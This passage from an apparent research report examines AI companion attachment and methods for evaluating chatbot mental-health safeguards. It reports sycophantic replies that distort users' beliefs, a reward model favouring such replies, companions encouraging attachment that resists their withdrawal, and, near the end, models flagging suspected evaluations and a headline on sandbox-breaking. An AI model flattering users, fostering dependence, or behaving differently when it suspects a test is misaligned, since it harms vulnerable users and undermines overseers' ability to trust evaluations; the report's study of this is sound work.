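There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar after correcting for this. Why the benefit lasted is also unclear, since activity logs showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use afterwards.

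Heavy daily users did not benefit more from stopping than light users did. This is weak evidence that long hours did not cause the loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial. People with older accounts did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who used Character.AI by choice, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an estimated loss of wellbeing through reduced contact of only about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use.

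Zhang and colleagues did not randomise their study, and they measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so people may have turned to a chatbot because they were already seeing less of others. Use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, but it did predict more companionship use, so attachment may grow out of habits that begin as entertainment or practical help.

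### When users hand over their judgement

Attachment may also affect what people believe and decide. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, Anthropic searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could weaken a user's judgement. The table uses Anthropic's example of someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative.

| What Claude might distort | How it could happen | Severe cases |
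|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude agrees that the partner is manipulative without asking anything further | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Values | Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a confrontational message, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were far more common, occurring in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Anthropic found emotional attachment to Claude in one in 1,200 conversations and dependency in one in 2,500, and reports that both made distortion more likely. Some people consulted Claude compulsively, including one who asked whether to shower or eat first.

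These rates measure the potential effects of conversations, because Anthropic could rarely see what happened afterwards. The study also estimates that there are about 76,000 severe cases of distorted belief a day on ChatGPT, assuming that the two chatbots and their users behave alike.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, and some expressed regret, as in "you made me do stupid things". Users who had apparently acted on a false belief stayed satisfied, presumably because they still held it. Under Anthropic's constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and a thumbs-up during the conversation is evidently a poor test of that.

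Anthropic also found that a reward model sometimes gave a higher score to a reply that could weaken the user's judgement than to one that wouldn't. The company concluded that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, since users usually asked Claude to decide for them.

### When the companion changes

A developer that decides to discourage attachment usually does so after many users have already become attached. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic roleplay for all users without warning, and companions that had returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

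De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Much of this was due to more posting overall, but the negative share of all posts also rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks in 2022. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes users who felt heartbroken and some who reported suicidal thoughts. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

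Software measured the tone of these posts, and people who write on a forum after an unwelcome change are not typical users. Even so, the comparison with the previous year suggests that the reaction was more than seasonal or routine complaints.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that users felt they had lost the original companion, because its personality had changed even though its name and face had not. Erasing a companion's memory can have a similar effect. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examined 866 Reddit posts about lost continuity in Replika and found grief after a December 2020 update wiped users' history with their companions.

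OpenAI had the same problem with a general assistant. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as a joke, which is unlikely to have helped. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days.

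*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that complained of losing a choice also tended to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief in public, so we can't tell from the study how many users suffered or for how long.

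*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts about the model up to the end of March 2026. Many concerned changes in its behaviour before it was retired, as well as access to it. From September 2025, OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations even for users who had chosen GPT-4o, so they could lose the familiar voice months before the model was retired.

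The main remedies so far have been to bring the old version back or give users notice. In March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February return to their original companion. That probably eased the loss, but restoring an old version also restores any faults it had. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, so the users who most wanted GPT-4o back may have included those it served worst. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

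If a company can't keep the old version because of a safety problem, the new one can at least tell users about the change. After the Replika change, a companion could have said, "The company has changed what I can do. It isn't because of anything you said." This would have been more truthful than "let's change the subject", and users would have been less likely to take the change as a rejection.

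### Is attachment the user's own business?

A reader who replied to OpenAI's head of model behaviour argued that adults in these relationships "aren't confused" about them and that OpenAI should trust its users. The reader added that there is no reason to interfere with the model if it is only code. But the rule is meant to protect the user, whatever the model is.

The argument from user choice is much stronger. In the British trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot did no measurable harm on average, and most participants presumably had other people to talk to. A housebound man with no visitors may gain more from an affectionate companion and has less human contact to lose. None of the trials specifically tested people like him, so developers can't cite them as proof that his attachment harms him.

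But in the same trial, talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot made people want more AI companionship afterwards. A company that claimed to respect this preference would be respecting something its own product had partly created. This is a good reason to let adults form attachments without training the chatbot to encourage them. The chatbot can return an adult's affection in a story they have chosen, but it shouldn't tell them that it will be lonely without them.

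### Would it help to present the chatbot as a tool?

In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that developers should treat chatbots mainly as tools that support human relationships. Users confide in a chatbot, but the chatbot has no vulnerability of its own to offer in return and can't be held to account. Signs of personality and warmth encourage people to forget this.

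Kirk and colleagues' results partly support this view, since relationship-seeking increased attachment without making the chatbot more helpful or improving users' health. Participants also grew to like the more distant chatbots over the month. However, of the people who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

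Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial already used ChatGPT mostly as a tool, yet they were less lonely without it. A label won't stop people from becoming attached. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that many users of general chatbots turn to them for emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to.

Perhaps only part of the tool view is useful. A developer could remove the chatbot's claims of human experience, need and suffering but keep its patience, humour and kindness. The British trial changed all of these together, so it can't show which of them creates the attachment. A trial that varied them separately would be very useful to anyone writing a target.

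### Can a bond lead back to other people?

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept attachment more readily when the user has other people to rely on. Evidence on human contact gives some support to this position. In Zhao and colleagues' exploratory analysis, more time with others and greater satisfaction with that time appeared to explain part of the fall in loneliness. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, less contact with people accounted for much of the link between companion use and lower wellbeing.

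However, none of the trials described here, including these two, tested a chatbot that encourages contact with other people. Such a trial would recruit people who already use a companion chatbot and randomly assign some of them to a version that asks about their other relationships. It should measure the hours participants spend with other people, because a chatbot can mention friends in every reply without changing how often the user contacts them.

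How the chatbot encourages contact with other people probably matters. Saying "You deserve connection with others too" is kind but leaves all the work to the user. If the user has mentioned a cousin, the chatbot could help write a message to her and ask a few days later whether she replied. For someone whose family is abusive, it could look for a club or a support group instead. Some users will have nobody to contact for a long time, and a chatbot that kept raising the subject would only remind them that they are alone.

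The developer also has to decide when the model should treat affection as a possible problem. Lindahl describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is looking for early signs of unhealthy attachment in court documents and simulated conversations but has not yet reported results. Until someone finds reliable signs, the model will have to rely on problems that users mention, such as missed work, lost sleep or unanswered calls from a daughter.

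## How can anyone tell whether the safeguards work?

After training a chatbot to notice when a user hints at suicide or stops answering her daughter's calls, a developer still has to find out what it does with real people. Nobody can read every conversation, but developers and outside researchers can send the model single messages, make it continue a real conversation that went badly, or have another model play a troubled user. They can also estimate failure rates from live traffic, study transcripts that users donate, or ask clinicians to grade replies. The same model can look nearly perfect by one of these methods and mediocre by another.

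### Single messages

The simplest test is to send the model one message and grade the reply. This takes few resources, and researchers can repeat it with the same wording on every new model. Anthropic built three groups of such messages about suicide and self-harm. The first group carries a clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods. The second is harmless, such as questions about prevention research, and in the third the user's intention is unclear. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the messages with clear risk and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones, about one in 1,300.

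The refusal rate matters because a model could avoid giving dangerous information by refusing everything. Anthropic gave no score for the unclear messages, which would include most indirect hints of distress.

A test of a few hundred messages is also too small to rule out a failure rate that would affect thousands of people. A model that fails once in 100 messages has about a 5% chance of passing 300 without a failure. If it gave a bad reply to one in 100 of the 1.2 million people who OpenAI estimated show signs of suicidal planning each week, 12,000 people a week would receive one. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 messages without a failure.

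### Whole conversations

Anthropic tested the same models in longer conversations. It ran all these tests without the Claude app's system prompt.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation with an older Claude model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

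In tests of single messages, Opus 4.1 was only 1.4 percentage points behind Opus 4.5. In conversations of several messages, Opus 4.1 failed 44% of the scenarios and Opus 4.5 failed 14%. A team that relied on single-message tests would have thought the problem was almost solved and missed most of the later improvement.

Graders also apply a stricter standard in the conversation test. They check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. The lower scores may therefore reflect this standard as well as the length of the conversation.

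For the last row, Anthropic used prefilling, as in its sycophancy tests. The conversations came from people who had mentioned mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm and had shared the exchange through the feedback button. Anthropic considers this the harder test, yet Opus 4.5 scored five points higher on it than on the ordinary conversation test. The two tests use different material, so the difference doesn't mean much.

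Prefilling has the advantage that real people wrote the users' messages, with their detours and spelling mistakes. But these people can't react to the new reply, and those who press a feedback button aren't typical users. The earlier mistakes also came from an older model, so the score doesn't measure how often the new one would make them. It does measure whether the new model could respond well in a conversation that its predecessor had mishandled. A companion company needs to know this before it replaces the model behind a character people have talked to for months.

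### Independent tests with simulated users

Outsiders rarely have access to real conversations, so they usually have one language model play the user and another, the *model judge*, grade the chatbot's replies against written criteria. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes one such system, SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intentions for the conversation, which makes 30 profiles. The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and the model judge scored the turns on 13 kinds of risk.

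Most of the nine chatbots showed clinically significant risk, though newer versions showed less. The risk usually built up over several turns and depended on the user's condition. Reassurance is normally kind, but if someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for it repeatedly, each reassuring answer can strengthen the compulsion. A general empathy score would count those answers as successes.

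Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes, creative writing about suicide and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting such distress. This weakness would put the user who wants help writing to her sister about the dog at risk, but a test that looked only for encouragement would still give these models high marks.

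SIM-VAIL covers more conditions than Transluce's project, including the insecure attachment that matters most for companion chatbots, but its 810 conversations include only three for each pairing of chatbot and user profile. If a chatbot fails one in 20 users with a given profile, three conversations will miss the problem 86% of the time. Transluce's project is better at finding uncommon failures because it has many more conversations.

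Audits also vary in their independence. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that SIM-VAIL's researchers came from several universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI, which is part of a company with its own chatbot.

Any test of this kind depends on its model judge, so SIM-VAIL had clinicians rate conversations as a check. Agreement between the two would show that the judge applies roughly the same standard as clinicians, but not that the simulated users resemble real ones. A language model playing a depressed person probably writes more clearly than a depressed person does. It also has to reveal the problem within SIM-VAIL's ten-turn limit, while a real user may take weeks to mention it or never do so.

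### What clinicians can add

Clinicians can notice a failure that a test for harmful content would miss. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 American therapists and trainees used a clinician-written codebook to assess OLMo-2-32B, an openly available model. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. Those replies might all pass a check for dangerous content, yet the user could feel dismissed and stop looking for help.

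The method is slow, and few people confide in OLMo. Clinicians also disagree about what makes a good reply, as Jafari and colleagues found. They judge the text without seeing what happens to the reader, so even if they all agreed, their judgements couldn't replace a trial that follows users' wellbeing.

### One update, three measures

OpenAI's October 2025 update is a useful example because the company published results from automated tests, clinicians and live traffic. The table shows OpenAI's figures and adds a column that uses the automated scores to calculate how much failures fell. For example, a rise in the score from 27% to 92% means that failures fell from 73% to 8%.

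| | Automated score, old to new | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in undesired replies, by clinicians' count | Estimated fall in failures in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | about 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of August 2025 |

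All three methods showed an improvement in all three areas, but the size of the improvement varied by method. The difference was largest for emotional reliance, where failures fell by 94% in the automated test and by 42% in the clinicians' count.

Part of the gap probably arises because OpenAI chose automated test cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, which exaggerates the gain. Two equally safe models might each fail 10% of conversations, though not the same ones. If a developer tests both models only on the conversations that the first one failed, the first will score close to zero and the second about 90%.

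The clinicians should have found a larger improvement, because they compared the update with GPT-4o, a worse model than the earlier GPT-5. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The choice of older model therefore doesn't explain the clinicians' lower figures.

Errors in the clinicians' labels may account for some of the difference. Suppose an old model gives 50 bad replies in 100 and a new one gives 10, a fall of 80%. If clinicians mislabel 15% of the bad replies and 15% of the good ones, they will still count 50 bad replies from the old model, but 22 from the new one (8.5 real failures and 13.5 good replies marked as bad). The fall will then look like 56%. A selective test can have the opposite effect and make an improvement look larger.

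OpenAI also described the same automated scores in two ways. Its announcement gives 92% as the share of replies that comply with its "desired behaviors". The addendum to the GPT-5 system card gives the same score as 0.926, but describes the measure as checking only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A disclaimer followed by a helpline number would pass that check, yet the Model Spec rejects it as a reply to someone who is suicidal. If the addendum's description is accurate, the score doesn't show how many of the replies that passed were good.

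The addendum splits the suicide and self-harm test in two. The new model scored 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 89.0% when they asked for instructions. OpenAI therefore published scores of 89%, 91% and 93% for one model on one subject on the same day, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

### Finding rare conversations in live traffic

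Estimates from live traffic should be the most realistic, because real users wrote the messages and received the replies, but the relevant conversations are hard to find. Signs of psychosis or mania are very rare. In a million messages with 100 true cases, a detector that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other messages will still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the flagged messages to be real cases, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary message in 10,000.

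These false alarms can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the old chatbot replied badly to 30 of the 99 people in trouble and the new one to 10, a fall of two thirds. A model judge grades all 1,099 flagged replies from each chatbot and wrongly fails 2% of the 1,000 ordinary ones, which adds 20 failures to each count. The count then falls from 50 to 30, a drop of only 40%.

Changing the detector can distort the comparison even more. If the company improves it between the two measurements, so that it raises only 200 false alarms, the judge will wrongly fail four ordinary replies the second time. The measured failure rate will then rise slightly, from 50 in 1,099 (4.5%) to 14 in 299 (4.7%), even though the chatbot has become much safer.

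OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can greatly change figures about such rare events. The people a detector misses are probably those who hint at a problem without naming it, and the chatbot may well miss those hints too. If so, the estimate leaves out some of the worst replies.

Outsiders can't check whether the safeguards work without access to users' conversations. A company could remove identifying details and let independent clinicians grade a random sample of the conversations its detector flagged, along with a sample of those it didn't flag. The second sample would have to be very large to contain any cases the detector missed, unless the company drew it from users with other warning signs.

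### An audit of donated transcripts

Researchers can obtain conversations without the companies' help by asking users for them. Chu and colleagues used transcripts that another team had collected with users' consent. Replika and Character.AI users donated 553 transcripts, and the researchers kept 145 after removing those that were too short to be useful or were roleplay unconnected with the user's own life. Another 386 transcripts came from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The version they used had a minimal system prompt and memory of earlier sessions.

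Replika supplied more than half of the roughly 47,000 turns from only 47 conversations, because a few were extremely long. The median conversation on every platform was about 30 turns.

The audit labels each user message together with the chatbot's reply. The message gets one of the five labels described earlier, such as internal distress or a significant belief. The reply gets one of seven: a boundary, pushback or referral; personal caring; practical advice; a follow-up question; validation of feelings; agreement with a belief; or something else. Researchers can then see how a chatbot tends to respond when a user is in a particular state.

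Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, labelled the exchanges, and two of the researchers labelled 300 by hand to check its work. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two researchers scored 0.66 with each other, and 0.70 and 0.59 with Gemini. But Gemini recognised only 29% to 34% of the replies that the researchers had labelled as boundaries, pushback or referrals. The chatbots may therefore have set limits or challenged users about three times as often as reported.

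#### How the method estimates a chatbot's habits

The researchers could have simply counted how often each kind of reply followed each kind of message. Inverse reinforcement learning adds the assumption that the chatbot acts as though it were earning a reward for its choices, including the effect of a reply on what the user says next. From the transcripts, the researchers first estimated how often each reply led to each user state. They then looked for the rewards that would make a chatbot behave like the real one. The result is a *response policy*, a set of probabilities:

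π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

Here *s* is the user's state, *a* is a kind of reply, and Q is the estimated long-run value of giving that reply in that state. The sum is over all seven kinds of reply, *b*. Suppose there were only three kinds of reply, and for internal distress the values were 1 for advice, 0.3 for a question and −1 for a referral. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.35 and 0.37, so the chatbot would give advice 61% of the time, ask a question 30% of the time and refer the user 8% of the time.

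On conversations not used for fitting, this method predicted replies about as well overall as smoothed counts did, and better for the rare states where mistakes are most dangerous. Readers can therefore accept most of the findings without believing that the chatbot pursues any reward. The policy also describes the whole product, including its system prompt and safety filters, so readers can't infer from it what the company trained the model to do.

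#### What the audit found

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Character.AI validated feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1, but its replies also fell into the "something else" group, mostly small talk and light roleplay, 17 points more often. Replika asked follow-up questions 22 points more often than Character.AI. When users asked for help, all three mainly gave advice, with no significant differences. GPT-4.1 agreed outright with users' beliefs several times as often as with anything else they said, but it most often responded to beliefs with a question.

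The clearest change over time was in GPT-4.1's follow-up questions. Their share fell by 6.5 percentage points a week when distress had an outside cause and by 8.3 points a week when it was internal, or about 20 and 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Over the same period, the share of boundaries, pushback and referrals in response to internal distress rose by about 11 points. Chu and colleagues found that 55% of these responses were boundary-setting, 37% were referrals and only 8% were pushback. So the model increasingly limited the conversation or referred users elsewhere, but seldom questioned what they said.

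The mix of user states stayed about the same from week to week, so changes in users' distress don't explain the decline. A second language model also found the decline when it labelled a sample of the conversations. But the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have asked fewer questions by the fourth week because it no longer needed to ask, for example, who the user's sister was. Users who had to explain everything again each week would not find the chatbot attentive. We don't know how users felt about being asked fewer questions, so we can't say whether the change did any harm.

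Some comparisons between groups of users are worrying but much less certain. GPT-4.1 asked users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness 27 points fewer follow-up questions about outside troubles than it asked other users. Replika asked these high-risk users 26 points more follow-up questions about internal distress. Chu and colleagues made 518 such comparisons and treat them as exploratory. Only five passed their strictest statistical test, and all five concern what people talked about rather than their psychological risk.

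The platforms are hard to compare. People chose which Replika and Character.AI conversations to donate and may have withheld the most painful or embarrassing ones. The Character.AI transcripts involve 112 characters whose instructions the researchers couldn't see. GPT-4.1 was a general assistant in a study, without the layers that surround ChatGPT. The decline over four weeks is a stronger result than the differences between platforms because it compares one system with itself.

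### Newer models and moving standards

OpenAI has replaced the model it tested in October 2025, and it warned at the time that future measurements might not be comparable. Its 2026 figures for GPT-5.5 Instant are relative gains, without the underlying rates, so they can't be compared directly with the 2025 results.

Anthropic reports results in system cards, which it publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, reports a score of 94% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had scored 86% a few months earlier, but some or all of the apparent drop to 64% may come from new grading criteria. Anthropic had updated its graders to look for crisis referrals and for problems with how the model presented its own role.

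The rise did not continue with the next models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 over several messages, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model's mental health results were comparable to Opus 5's.

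Saying that a new model is "comparable" to the previous one is a weak assurance when a company releases a model every month or two. If each of five versions scored one point worse than the last, each drop might fall within the margin of error, but the total decline would be five points. Testing every new model against the same older version would reveal this decline.

In November, the commentator thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the general safeguard scores of Anthropic's newest model had slipped somewhat. He wasn't worried, because most scores were still very high and he suspected that the model was often right and the grading criteria wrong. He may be right, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether the fault lies with the model or the criteria.

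Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners, says the industry has not yet agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what counts as an appropriate reply. Anthropic's 94% and OpenAI's 91% therefore don't show which chatbot is safer.

### Why an app may behave differently

A researcher who tests a chatbot through a developer interface may be testing a version that few users encounter. Anthropic reported in its June card that updates to the Claude app's system prompt largely dealt with the regressions on suicide and self-harm while the company worked on a lasting fix through training. In September, Anthropic also found that the app's safety instructions improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

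This is reassuring for people who use Claude's own app. But a company that builds a companion on Claude writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't automatically get the fix. Its users may get the weaker behaviour that Anthropic measured in the model alone, from a character designed to be affectionate. A model developer that tests only its own app won't find this problem.

Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude's consumer app using free and paid accounts, with memory and web search on and off. When testers signalled a crisis, the app offered a direct way to call or text the American crisis line, and it kept its safeguards in place when they pushed back or changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues tested a later Claude model without the app and found that it usually dropped its referral after one refusal. The studies used different models and defined persistence differently, but a crisis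 button that stays on the screen could explain part of the difference in results.

An app can perform worse than the model inside it because its memory may carry a false assumption from one conversation into the next, or its filters may fail. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its automatic blocks had missed some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

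The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models flagged suspected evaluations more often than any other recent Claude model, and the company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A simulated user who moves neatly from sadness to suicidal intent in ten messages may be easy to recognise as a test. Prefilled conversations from real people are probably harder to recognise.

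### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. One plausible reason is that developers have mostly trained and tested their models on short exchanges. Another is that in a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies act as examples of how to continue. Chu and colleagues found some evidence for this: knowing the chatbot's previous reply improved their predictions of the next one, beyond what the user's state explained. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an app may shorten or drop the beginning of a very long conversation. If a user mentioned an overdose in the fifth message, the chatbot may no longer have access to that message by the five-hundredth.

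Long conversations would be riskier even if a chatbot's safeguards didn't weaken as the conversation went on. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 1% over ten replies and 39% over 500. A test that stops after ten turns, as SIM-VAIL does, will make such a chatbot look very safe, but its heaviest users will probably get a dangerous reply eventually.

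OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The company didn't say in its announcement whether this means 95% of conversations or 95% of replies. If it means replies, and each reply had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, only 13% of conversations with 40 replies would be free of failures.

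A tester can check whether a safeguard weakens as a conversation goes on, or just has more chances to fail, by cutting one long conversation after 10, 50 and 200 messages and adding the same final message each time. If that message is "I don't think I'll be here next week" and the chatbot asks about suicide after 10 messages but not after 200, the length or content of the conversation has weakened the safeguard. Repeating the test with many conversations, including some long ones about cooking or football, would show whether length or content was responsible. Companion chatbot companies have more long conversations than anyone else, and could run this test with transcripts from users who agree to it.
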